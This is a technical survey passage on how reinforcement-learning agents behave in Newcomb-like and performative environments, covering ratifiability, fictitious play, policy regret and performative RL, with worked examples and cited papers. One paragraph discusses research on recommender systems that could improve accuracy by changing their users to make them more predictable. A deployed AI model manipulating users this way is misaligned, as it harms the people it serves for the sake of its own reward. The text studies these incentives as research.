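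The temperature after n rounds was n^(−k), so a larger k means faster cooling. Bell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. This is a reasonable test because a learner that always goes to Aleppo would value it at only 5. They ran 20,000 simulations for each k at intervals of 0.025, and 510,000 for each k at intervals of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. Learners that cooled slowly reliably reached the mixed policy, and faster cooling made this less likely. The curve of this share against k has a kink at k = 0.5, which appears consistently across their experiments but which they don't explain. They remark that convergence was often slow for such simple problems.

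Fast cooling can fail for the same reason that a learner without exploration can keep one-boxing. Suppose a few bad early results leave the learner's estimate for Damascus below 5. Once the temperature is low, the learner almost never tries Damascus again, and it settles on always going to Aleppo. That policy is weakly ratifiable, like any deterministic policy, but it earns 5 instead of 6.67.

In another simple problem, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, softmax didn't seem to converge at all. The opponent draws its move from the same policy as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Bell and colleagues simulated five learners whose temperature after t rounds was 1/log t. Based on the results, they conjecture that slowly cooling softmax learners do not converge in this game, but they couldn't prove it.

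It may be better if value learners don't converge in this game, because any that meets the two conditions and does converge ends up with the worst possible policy. That policy, the only strongly ratifiable one, is to play each move a third of the time. The agent and its opponent then win equally often, but a win earns the agent 1 and a loss earns it −10, so it averages −3 per round. The best policies always play the same move, so that every round is a draw and the agent earns 0. They aren't ratifiable, because against an opponent who always plays rock, for example, paper would earn 1.

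### How often the learner takes each action

A learner whose policy never settles may still take each action a stable share of the time in the long run. Bell and colleagues prove three conditions on these shares for bandits with γ = 0 and learners whose exploration fades to zero. At almost any moment, such a learner is nearly certain to take one particular action. An action's committed reward is the average reward it brings when the agent always takes it. In the Newcomb bandit, this is 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing.

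The first condition is that all actions with a positive long-run share give the same reward when the learner is committed to them. The learner takes such an action mostly while nearly committed to it, so its estimate of the action's value approaches that reward. If one of these actions gave a lower reward under commitment than another, the learner would eventually stop favouring it.

If the learner keeps taking two or more actions a positive share of the time, something must also make it switch between them. For each of these actions, some other action must therefore be worth at least as much while the learner is committed to the first. Otherwise, the learner would have some chance of never switching away each time it came to favour the first action, and it would eventually stick with that action for good.

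The third condition covers an action that the learner tries infinitely often, but whose share of the learner's choices shrinks to zero. Suppose the learner tries this rare action mostly while nearly committed to one of its frequent actions. Then either the rare action is worth no more than the frequent actions' committed reward during at least one of those commitments, or its own committed reward is lower than theirs.

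In the Newcomb bandit, these conditions rule out any lasting mixture of the two actions, because the reward is 10 for an agent committed to one-boxing and 5 for an agent committed to two-boxing. They allow the share of either action to approach 1, even though, by the main theorem, the policy cannot converge to one-boxing. The share of one-boxing can approach 1 because the third condition depends on the reward of 5 for committed two-boxing, not the 15 that two-boxing would yield to an agent committed to one-boxing.

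A worked case shows how this can happen. Suppose that an ε-greedy learner with ε fixed at 0.1 uses the plain average of everything an action has earned as its estimate for that action. While it favours one-boxing, p is 0.9, so one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing 14. While it favours two-boxing, p is 0.1 and the averages are 1 and 6. If it has favoured one-boxing in a share x of its past rounds, then over a long run its estimates are about

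One-boxing: (8x + 0.1) / (0.8x + 0.1)

Two-boxing: (5.4 − 4x) / (0.9 − 0.8x)

At x = 0.5, for example, these are 8.2 and 6.8. One-boxing has the higher estimate whenever x is between about 0.17 and 0.83, so a learner in this range favours one-boxing until x reaches 0.83. It then stays around that value, earning about 8.8 per round. A learner that starts below 0.17 eventually favours two-boxing all the time and earns 5.5.

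The first learner does well because its estimates are out of date. Whenever it switches to two-boxing, the predictor responds at once and the average for two-boxing falls quickly. The average for one-boxing hardly changes, because the learner now rarely one-boxes and the average still reflects what one-boxing earned when the predictor expected it. The learner therefore soon switches back. This doesn't contradict the main theorem, since the learner's policy never converges and keeps jumping between p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. But "value learners two-box" is too simple a summary of the theorem, because what a learner does can depend on its history and on how it averages its data.

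Stable action frequencies are also a poor guide to what the agent earns. In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy learner might favour each city half the time, and so choose each as often as the best policy does. But Death responds to the learner's current policy, not its long-run average. With ε = 0.01, the learner earns about 0.2 per round, while choosing at random every time would earn it 5.

In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors the same kind of instability helps. Bell and colleagues believe that ε-greedy learners don't even reach stable shares in this game, though they have no rigorous proof. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the learners kept switching moves, staying longer with each one as time went on. At almost any moment, the learner and its opponent are playing the same move and drawing, so the learner earns about −0.09 per round, far better than the −3 of the only policy it could have settled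 on.

### When value learning finds the best policy

In many cases, the learner still ends up with the best policy. The simplest are those where the environment responds too weakly to change which policy is best. Aryal and colleagues study a version of Newcomb's problem with 1 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. Their predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1, and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. Always one-boxing then earns 10(2α − 1) − 1 more than always two-boxing, so it is better only when α is above 0.55. A value learner that ends up two-boxing earns 1 less per round than a one-boxer at an accuracy of 0.6, and 9 less with a perfect predictor.

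Value learning also handles the versions of Newcomb's problem that are ordinary MDPs. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) applied unmodified reinforcement-learning algorithms to Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and reported that the algorithms ended up maximising expected utility. This is expected when the chance of a full box depends only on the action, so the result is not evidence about a predictor that reads the policy.

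A pure adversary is not a problem either. Suppose the agent plays a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, against an opponent who sees its policy and plays a best response. Bell and colleagues note that only a maximin policy, which has the best guaranteed result against any opponent, can be ratifiable in this game. So if the learner settles at all, it settles on the best policy. This is why some value learners come to play each move with equal probability in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

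When several policies are ratifiable, the outcome can depend on where the learner starts. In Bell and colleagues' coordination game, the agent and an opponent who follows the same policy each get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If the agent chooses a with probability x, then a is worth 2x and b is worth 1 − x. Always choosing a is ratifiable and earns 2, the best possible. Always choosing b is also ratifiable but earns 1, as is choosing a with probability 1/3, which earns 0.67. A learner that chooses a with probability above 1/3 finds that a is better and moves towards it, while a learner below 1/3 moves towards b.

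*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) gives a related result for several Q-learners that each keep their own table. If their joint learning process comes close enough to a strict Nash equilibrium, in which every player would lose by deviating alone, it converges there with high probability. In the coordination game, both players choosing b is also a strict equilibrium, so the same stability can keep the learners at this poor outcome as well as at a good one.

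### Fictitious play and Nash equilibrium

Game theorists have known similar results for decades. In fictitious play, a learning rule from 1951, each player assumes that the others will keep choosing moves in the same proportions as before, and plays the best reply. Fictitious play can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, just as a value learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues observe that when an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. Defecting is therefore the only ratifiable policy for two copies of a program in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both would do better if they cooperated.

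Fictitious play can fail in a similar way. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it may never converge. It does converge in two-player zero-sum games and, apart from exceptional cases, in two-player games where each player has two moves.

Even so, an NDP differs from a game, in which the other players have their own goals and choose the best response they can. In an NDP, the environment may respond to the policy in any way. Bell and colleagues think this suits cases such as human drivers, who probably don't reason rationally about rare disasters like crashes and have only a simplified idea of how an autonomous vehicle behaves. Game theory has the advantage that, by assuming everyone is rational, it can be used to predict and advise all the players at once, whereas an NDP describes one agent's choices and takes the environment's response as given.

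When the others do respond rationally, the closest match is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds to it. The company with the cautious cars would be the leader, and the other drivers its followers. A leader does best by comparing the results of each strategy after the followers have responded, and the best strategy need not be a best reply to those responses. A value learner keeps looking for the best reply to whatever response it currently gets, so it can give up a commitment that was working well.

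### Later work

Bell and colleagues left open whether their results on action shares extend beyond bandits, how fast value learners converge, whether algorithms that adjust a policy directly behave the same way, and whether learners are guaranteed to do well in any narrower class of NDP. Aryal and colleagues cite the main theorem but do not extend it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that no single algorithm is both rational and convergent in general games. It cites 2003 experiments by Hu and Wellman on a grid game with a single equilibrium set of action values. Independent Q-learning converged in 20% of trials. Nash-Q, which replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with the value of a Nash equilibrium, converged in 100%. In a game with three equilibria, Nash-Q converged in only 68% to 90% of trials. Nash-Q also has to observe every other agent's rewards,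 and its table grows exponentially with the number of players. Even when it converges, the result may not be good. For example, it learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) answers the question about narrower classes more directly, by proving that a modified Q-learner can find the best shared policy in symmetric games. After each step, every agent observes its own reward and a single bit that records whether all agents took the same action, and it updates its table only if they did. The steps it learns from are then just like steps in an MDP in which one agent picks an action for everybody, so the standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies. With probability 1, all the agents' tables converge to the same values, and taking the highest-valued action in each state gives the best deterministic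 policy they could all follow.

For two copies in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, the entries converge to 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so both copies cooperate. Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because the table is not accurate in their sense. An agent that defected while the other cooperated would earn 3, but the algorithm discards every such step. In the Newcomb bandit, a learner that ignored every round with a wrong prediction would likewise value one-boxing at 10 and two-boxing at 5.

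Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the algorithm in an iterated prisoner's dilemma and in a simulated fishery with up to 200 agents. It learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where independent Q-learners defected, and it sustained the fish stock with equal catches. They acknowledge that agents using the algorithm are vulnerable to others that defect. The algorithm also considers only deterministic policies, which can reduce the reward its agents get. Suppose two agents each get a reward of 10 for choosing different cities and 0 for choosing the same one. Every step that the algorithm learns from then has a reward of 0, so it has no basis for preferring either city. Two agents that each chose at random would get 5 on average.

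## Can the predictor be written into the state?

A defender of value learning can reply that the designer has chosen the wrong state. A predictor must base its prediction on something, such as the agent's past behaviour. If the state includes everything the predictor knows, the next reward depends only on the state and the action, and the environment is an ordinary MDP again. Q-learning's usual guarantees then apply, and the agent doesn't need a decision theory.

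This reply is correct for a large class of environments. When others respond only to what has already happened, the complete history can always serve as the state. The reply also works for the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues set aside, in which the predictor foresees the agent's actual choice. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α whichever action the agent takes. With the payoffs of the Newcomb bandit, one-boxing has an expected value of 10α and two-boxing has an expected value of 5 + 10(1 − α). Neither value depends on the policy, so an unmodified Q-learner finds the better action, which is one-boxing when α > 0.75.

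### A predictor that expects repetition

Suppose the agent faces the two boxes again and again, and the predictor always expects it to repeat its last action. The opaque box is then full if the agent one-boxed last time and empty if it two-boxed.

| Last action | Pay for one-boxing now | Pay for two-boxing now |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxed | 10 | 15 |
| Two-boxed | 0 | 5 |

If the state omits the last action, the problem becomes the Newcomb bandit again, because an agent that one-boxes with probability p in every round finds the opaque box full with probability p. Adding the last action to the state makes the payoffs in each row of the table the same under every policy.

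The best policy now depends on the discount factor γ. Two-boxing adds 5 to the current reward. One-boxing fills the next opaque box, which adds 10 to the next reward whatever the agent does then, or 10γ after discounting. One-boxing is therefore better exactly when 10γ > 5, or γ > 1/2. This comparison is the same in every round and doesn't depend on the agent's other choices, so no policy that mixes or alternates the two actions can do better. With γ = 0.9, the optimal action values after one-boxing are 100 for one-boxing again and 96 for two-boxing. After two-boxing, they are 90 for one-boxing and 86 for two-boxing again.

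A learner with γ = 0 still two-boxes. Its action values are the payoffs in the table, where two-boxing is better by 5 in both rows. It earns 5 per round, while an agent that always one-boxes earns 10. The learner's state is complete, its estimates are correct and its policy is optimal for γ = 0. But in the original Newcomb bandit the predictor responds to the policy immediately, so one-boxing is the best policy even at γ = 0. The MDP with the last action as its state is a different problem, because one-boxing there lowers the current payoff and raises the next one.

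*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a very similar test, in which an agent with γ = 0 plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The agent passes if it defects. The test reflects a problem with recommender systems, which can improve their accuracy by making their users easier to predict. Designers might try to prevent this by making the system ignore future rewards, which is what setting γ = 0 is meant to do. In the test, however, Q-learning sometimes cooperated. So did learners under population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst 20% of a group of learners with modified copies of the best. This selection can favour cooperation because it compares learners after many steps, by which time earlier cooperation has increased their rewards. Both methods passed when Krueger and colleagues rotated the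 learners through several copies of the environment, so that a learner no longer faced the results of its own last move.

Raising γ would make the agent one-box, but a recommender that values future rewards also has a reason to change its users, which worried Krueger and colleagues.

If the predictor has a longer memory, the remedy requires a higher discount factor γ and more states. Suppose the predictor picks one of the agent's last m actions at random and expects that action again. One-boxing now adds 10/m to the expected reward in each of the next m rounds. Because of this delay, one-boxing is optimal only if γ is above about 0.87 for m = 10, or about 0.984 for m = 100. The state must also record the last m actions in order, which takes 1,024 states for m = 10 and about 10^30 for m = 100.

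### What a record of actions leaves out

In Newcomb's original problem, the agent chooses only once. A designer can still make the contents of the opaque box the state, and the payoffs are then the same as in the table above, with "full" and "empty" in place of the last action. But there is no later round for one-boxing to improve, so two-boxing is better by 5 in both states, whatever γ is. The policy still affects the chance that the agent starts with a full box. Making the box's contents the state therefore only moves the dependence on the policy from the rewards to the distribution over starting states, which an MDP also requires to be fixed.

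A value learner misses this effect because the value it learns for a state counts only rewards from that state onward. It can learn exactly what each action is worth when the box is full without learning why the box is full. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) calls this kind of learning "updateful" and contrasts it with a more "updateless" kind that also counts past rewards.

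Repeating the game doesn't help if the predictor reads the policy before the agent has acted. Suppose a company releases two new versions of its driving software on the same day, and other companies' cars run copies of each version before meeting it on the road. Neither version has any history, yet the other cars may treat them differently from the first junction. A state made from past actions is the same for both versions, so it can't account for the difference.

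Others may also respond to what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behaviour. For example, suppose other cars cut in front of the agent's car with the same probability y that it would give way. A trip on which nobody cuts in is worth 10. If another car does cut in, giving way is worth 5 and refusing, which risks a crash, is worth 0. The car's average reward is

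10(1 − y) + 5y²

The value is 10 for a car that would never give way and 5 for one that always would. But whenever another car cuts in, giving way is worth 5 more than refusing, so a value learner learns to give way. The history of a car that follows the best policy contains no refusals, because nobody ever cuts in.

A designer could even put the policy itself into the state. In the Newcomb bandit, the state would be p, the current probability of one-boxing, and the reward would depend only on the state and the action. But in an MDP the agent can choose any action probabilities in any state, whereas being in state p already means one-boxing with probability p. The agent can't respond to the state p = 0.9 by always two-boxing, because it would then be in the state p = 0. The learning rule, rather than any single action, also sets the next state, often by changing p slightly in response to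 many past rewards.

The designer could instead make the choice of p the action. A learner that tried different values of p would then find that p = 1 is best. This produces an ordinary bandit, but its actions are whole policies, so the learner no longer estimates the values of one-boxing and two-boxing.

### Two kinds of regret

Even when a suitable state exists, the agent may not know what it is. Researchers in online learning study how well an agent can do anyway, and measure its performance by regret, the shortfall against the best fixed course of action in hindsight. External regret, the standard measure, is calculated as if the opponent would have behaved the same whatever the agent had done. Policy regret takes into account how the opponent would have responded to the alternative.

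The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Here are the results of 100 rounds against the predictor that expects repetition, starting with a full box:

| Agent | Total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Always two-boxes | 510 | 0 | 490 |

The one-boxer's external regret is 500 because two-boxing every time would have earned 1,500 if the predictor had kept filling the opaque box. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) object in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent responds to one sequence of actions while the agent secretly plays another. They add that an agent can achieve low external regret without learning to choose well, by provoking the opponent into punishing every action equally so that no alternative looks better.

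In this theory, a learner does well if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, because its average shortfall per round then goes to zero. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can guarantee this for policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. Every learner takes some action in the first round with positive probability q. The opponent imposes a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner took that action first, and no loss otherwise. The learner's expected loss is about qT, while an agent that always took a different action would lose nothing. The learner's external regret is zero, since its later actions don't affect its losses.

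This opponent is easy to write into the state, which only has to record whether the learner's first action was the bad one. The environment is then an MDP, but the learner can't use its experience to do better, because it never plays the first round again. Q-learning's convergence guarantee doesn't apply, because the learner can't keep visiting every state.

### Opponents with short memories

Learning becomes possible if the opponent's response depends only on the agent's current action and its last m actions. Arora and colleagues adapt an ordinary bandit algorithm by making it repeat each action for a block of τ rounds and learn only from the block's average. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent responds as if the agent had always taken that action. With blocks of 100 rounds against the predictor that expects repetition, one-boxing averages at least 9.9 per round and two-boxing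 at most 5.1. Even a learner with γ = 0 and no record of its last action would therefore learn to one-box.

Longer blocks waste fewer rounds on responses to old actions, but they also give the learner fewer averages to learn from. If the original algorithm's external regret over J rounds grows as √J, then leaving out constants, the policy regret of the adapted version is at most about

τ · √(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

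With blocks of length T^(1/3), the first two terms both grow as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the blocks are about 100 rounds long and the regret is on the order of 10,000. The method works without knowledge of m. Its regret bound grows in proportion to m + 1, while a table with an entry for every recent history grows exponentially with m. Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that no bandit algorithm can guarantee a better rate than T^(2/3) against all opponents of this kind.

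*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that low policy regret and low external regret can be incompatible. In its example, an agent whose last two actions were the same earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If its last two actions differed, it earns 0 whatever it does. The best policy is to repeat one action forever, which earns 1/2 per round. But over T rounds the external regret of this policy is about T/2, because in almost every round the other action would have earned 1. An agent can keep its external regret low only by earning almost nothing, which makes its policy regret high.

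The conflict goes away if both players use algorithms that have low external regret and are stable, meaning the opponent's last m actions hardly affect the algorithm's next action. Many standard algorithms qualify, and two players who use them also have low policy regret. They can still do badly, though. In a prisoner's dilemma, two such learners end up defecting, and neither has much policy regret because its opponent would barely have reacted to a few rounds of cooperation.

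In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) criticise the stability assumption for restricting how far opponents can adapt. They also argue that the m-round limit on memory is too strict for repeated games, because an early action can have lasting effects even when every player has a short memory. For example, a player who cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round needs to remember only one round, but a single defection makes them defect for ever.

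Liu and colleagues propose a measure of regret that compares the agent with strategies that can react to the history. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 0.2 per round. Two tit-for-tat players, who cooperate first and then copy each other's last move, get 0.6 each. The tit-for-tat players' external regret grows in proportion to T, while their regret on the new measure grows more slowly. Keeping this regret low requires limits on the opponents' memory, on the memory of the comparison strategies, and on how much those strategies change over time. Even then, the optimisation problem is non-convex, so an algorithm can get stuck at a strategy that is better than similar ones but far from the best.

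### Recovering from mistakes

*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) allows the environment to depend on the whole history and instead considers whether an agent can recover from its mistakes. An environment is recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still, infinitely often, bring the average reward as close to the best level as an optimal policy would. An environment with an opponent who permanently punishes the agent for its first action is not recoverable.

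An environment is value-stable if recovery is also fast, meaning that after any k actions, an agent that then learned the truth could catch up with one that had acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. The predictor that expects repetition is value-stable because past mistakes lead to at most one empty box, a loss of 10. Every finite MDP in which some policy visits every state infinitely often is also value-stable.

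Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable set of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best long-run average reward in all of them. The agent goes through the candidate environments in order, acts on the first one that fits its experience, and sometimes tests others in which it could earn a higher reward. Fast recovery keeps the reward lost to these tests small. If the environments are only recoverable, the agent can still get close to the best average infinitely often, but its average may fall between those times.

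A further example shows why slow recovery is a problem. Suppose action a always gives a reward of 1. In one environment, action b never gives any reward. In the others, b gives a reward of 2 once the agent has taken a at least s times and has taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total, where s differs between environments. An agent that has taken a 1,000 times must then take b more than 1,000 times in a row to test whether b gives a reward. If it keeps running such tests and b never does, its average reward will repeatedly drop to one half or below. If it stops testing, it may miss an average reward of 2. No policy therefore does as well as possible in all of these environments.

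The main theorem gives no information about how long learning takes, and Arora and colleagues (2012) describe the algorithm as intractable. The theorem also covers only environments that respond to what the agent has done and observed, so it doesn't apply to a predictor that reads the policy.

### Opponents who respond to the policy

An opponent who knows the agent's learning algorithm can exploit it if the algorithm has low external regret. Okumura (2026), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, describes an advertiser who leaves its bidding to such an algorithm. Suppose the advertiser values each slot at either 4 or 6, and the platform knows the algorithm but not the value. The platform charges 5 for a while and watches whether the algorithm learns to buy. If it does, the value must be 6, and the platform charges just under 6 from then on. Otherwise it charges just under 4. Buying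 is still the best fixed action at the new price, so the algorithm keeps buying, and the platform collects nearly the whole value. Okumura proves that an opponent can exploit every algorithm with low external regret in this way.

Okumura's alternative first explores briefly in a way that doesn't depend on the advertiser's value. It then learns as usual while testing whether the platform's terms still look stationary, and permanently stops buying if they change in a way that suggests exploitation. This threat limits what the platform can gain by adapting. If the platform thinks both values are equally likely, the single price that earns it the most is 4. An advertiser with a value of 6 would make a profit of 2 per slot at that price, so it is guaranteed at least that much in the long run.

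*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies a broader class of opponents who respond to policies. A Markov game adds a second player to an MDP, and that player's actions also affect the rewards and transitions. In each episode, the opponent chooses a policy based on the learner's policies so far, including the current one. A predictor that reads only the current policy is an opponent with a memory of one. If the opponent has a memory of zero and a fixed response, the learner faces an ordinary MDP.

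Policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes if the opponent remembers every past policy. If the opponent has a limited memory but can change how it responds from one episode to the next, the number of episodes needed for learning can grow exponentially with episode length. Even if the response follows a fixed rule and depends only on the current policy, it can be too hard to learn, because seeing the response to one policy may not help the learner predict the response to another. The learner may then have to try a large share of its policies. With 2 actions, 10 states and 5 steps per episode, there are 2^50 deterministic policies, or about 10^15.

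Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also assume that the opponent is consistent, meaning it responds similarly to similar policies. For consistent opponents with limited memory and a fixed response rule, they give algorithms whose policy regret grows as √T, where T is now the number of episodes. This is better than the T^(2/3) rate for bandits, where the opponent may change its response rule every round.

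*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate to learners that can't see the full state, and proves that no algorithm can improve on it by more than factors such as the length of an episode and logarithms of T. The result assumes that the opponent follows a fixed rule based on the learner's last m policies, and that its response varies smoothly with how the learner's behaviour looks to the opponent. The learner's observations must also reveal differences between possible worlds within a few steps. A further result removes the limit on memory, provided that the influence of old policies fades geometrically. The algorithm keeps the same policy for many episodes, but drops it early if the data contradict the model used to choose it.

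Arora's algorithm keeps one set of models of the world and another of how the opponent responds to each policy, and the true world and the true response must be in those sets. An embedded agent may not be able to meet that condition. The algorithm also predicts how the opponent would behave under policies the learner has not yet tried, and a table of action values doesn't contain the information needed to do that.

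## Does it help to evaluate whole policies?

An agent can solve the Newcomb bandit by treating each probability of one-boxing as a separate option and comparing their rewards. Larger problems have too many policies for an agent to try them all, so it needs a way to search among them. Performative reinforcement learning studies this search. Its name comes from performative prediction, the study of predictions that affect what they predict, such as a traffic forecast that leads drivers to take a different road.

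### Stable and optimal policies

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the framework. Let V(π, π′) be the expected discounted reward of following π in the environment that results when others respond to π′. Then:

- π is performatively stable if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π) for every policy π′.
- π is performatively optimal if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π′) for every policy π′.

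A stable policy only has to beat the alternatives in the environment it produces, whereas an optimal policy has to beat what each alternative would achieve in the environment that alternative would produce.

In Mandal and colleagues' one-state example, an agent takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b, where ε is a positive number below ¼. Whenever θ is above zero, b has the higher reward, so the only stable policy is to always take b, which gives ½ per step. But the reward for b is above ½ only if the agent sometimes takes a. A policy's expected reward per step is ½ + εθ(1 − 2θ), which is highest at θ = ¼. The stable policy falls short of this optimum by less than 1/32 per step. The gap is larger in the Newcomb bandit, where the stable policy of always two-boxing gets a reward of 5 and the optimal policy of always one-boxing gets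 10.

When the objective is plain expected reward, a policy is stable from every starting state exactly when it is strongly ratifiable. If π takes only the highest-valued actions in the environment it produces, then its values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation for that environment, so π is optimal there. Conversely, if π is optimal there from every state, then each action it takes must have the highest value, because otherwise the agent could do better by shifting probability to another action. The equivalence requires stability from every starting state because Mandal and colleagues average a policy's value over a distribution of starting states. A policy can therefore be stable in their sense and still choose badly in states it never reaches.

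Mandal and colleagues cite Bell and colleagues' paper as a possible precedent but write that its setting has no notion of equilibrium. The paper does have one, ratifiability, and both groups used Kakutani's theorem to prove that a solution exists when the environment responds continuously.

### The two parts of the gradient

The gradient of a policy's value gives the direction in which to change the policy to increase its value fastest. In the Newcomb bandit the policy is a single number, so the gradient is just a slope. Let p be the probability with which the agent one-boxes and p′ the probability that the predictor expects. Then

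V(p, p′) = p × 10p′ + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p′) = 5 + 10p′ − 5p

If p rises while p′ stays fixed, the value changes at a rate of −5. If p′ rises while p stays fixed, the value changes at a rate of +10. When the agent changes its policy, the predictor's expectation changes with it, so the true slope is −5 + 10 = +5. A value learner moves towards two-boxing because it accounts only for the −5.

More data from the same policy would not help. An agent that one-boxes half the time for a million rounds can estimate precisely that two-boxing pays 5 more, but those rounds contain no information about what the predictor would do if p were 0.6. The agent can find that out only by trying another policy or by using a model it already has of how the predictor responds.

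*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the general form of this split. The gradient is the sum of the term that standard policy-gradient methods use, a term for how the rewards shift with the policy, and a term for how the transitions shift with it. The Newcomb bandit has no transitions, so its gradient has only the standard term and the reward term. For the cautious cars, the transition term would account for other drivers cutting in more often.

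Most methods in this field add a regularizer to the objective, which is an extra term that favours spread-out policies. A common choice is an entropy bonus. For two actions, the entropy is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is zero for a deterministic policy and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when p is one half. The agent maximises its expected reward plus λ times the entropy, where λ is the weight of the bonus. The slope of the entropy is ln((1 − p)/p), so with λ = 5 the Newcomb bandit has these two solutions:

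| Policy | Condition | Probability of one-boxing | Average pay, without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | −5 + 5 ln((1 − p)/p) = 0 | 0.27 | 6.34 |
| Optimal | +5 + 5 ln((1 − p)/p) = 0 | 0.73 | 8.66 |

A softmax learner with a temperature of 5 ends up at exactly the stable policy. The bonus pulls both policies towards an even mixture, but it doesn't correct the sign of the slope for an agent that ignores the predictor's response.

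### Repeated retraining

The simplest way to look for a stable policy is to retrain repeatedly. The agent deploys a policy, observes the environment that results, computes the best policy for that environment as if the environment were fixed, and deploys the new policy. A policy is stable if retraining returns the same policy.

Without a regularizer, the process may never end. In Death in Damascus, the agent can switch for ever between always staying and always fleeing. Mandal and colleagues prevent such cycles by subtracting a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squares of the occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. With one state and γ = 0, this is simply the probability of each action. If the agent last stayed with probability d, retraining with the penalty gives a new probability of

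½ − (10/λ) · (d − ½)

as long as this is between 0 and 1. With λ = 20, the distance from an even mixture halves each time, so a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.3, then 0.6, then 0.45. With λ = 5, the distance doubles until the agent is back to alternating between always staying and always fleeing. Retraining converges here only if λ is above 10.

Mandal and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They assume that when the occupancy measure changes by some distance, the rewards change by at most ε_r times that distance and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times it. With S states, retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective if

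λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

In Death in Damascus, ε_r is 10, so the theorem's lower bound on λ is 240, although any λ above 10 is enough. The bound grows quickly with the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 it is 10,000 times as large as at γ = 0 for the same sensitivities.

Their experiments also suggest that retraining can converge under weaker conditions than the theorem requires. They used a small grid in which one agent chose the direction of a shared piece and several others could override that agent at a penalty, with γ = 0.9. The others responded to the first agent's policy through a softmax rule, with a parameter that controlled how abruptly they responded. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when the response was very abrupt. With a much smoother response, it still converged only when λ was large enough, and it converged faster as λ increased.

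Real environments may respond gradually, as other drivers would to the cautious cars. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, model this by letting the environment in each round depend on both the previous environment and the policy. If the agent keeps its policy long enough, the environment settles, and Rank and colleagues call a policy stable if it is optimal in the resulting environment. They study agents that keep each policy for several rounds before retraining, and propose a version that also uses the data from those rounds, which converged faster than earlier methods in their simulations. Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extend repeated retraining to a class of MDPs that can have very many states.

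All of these methods aim for a stable policy, so in the Newcomb bandit they would lead the agent to two-box, except for any mixing the regularizer causes. This matters less if the environment hardly responds to the policy. Mandal and colleagues prove that, with a suitable λ, the performance gap between their stable policy and the optimal one goes to zero as ε_r and ε_p do.

### Mixtures of policies

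When others respond abruptly to an agent's policy, there may be no stable policy. This happens in the version of Death in Damascus where Death goes to Damascus if the agent stays there with probability one half or more, and otherwise goes to Aleppo. The agent can still come close to stability by tossing a coin before each episode to choose between two policies, if Death sees which policy the coin selected. Suppose the agent stays with probability 0.5 after heads and 0.499 after tails. Death is then in Damascus after heads and in Aleppo after tails, and the agent earns 4.995 on average. Any single policy would earn 5 on average if Death's location after each toss stayed the same. The mixture is therefore within 0.005 of being stable, and the agent can make this difference as small as it likes.

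Two papers on ordinary prediction problems show that stable mixtures are easy to find. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm whose external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds converges to stability. This makes sense because external regret and stability both compare alternatives with the environment held fixed. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method that needs exponentially fewer deployments and doesn't assume that the environment's response is continuous.

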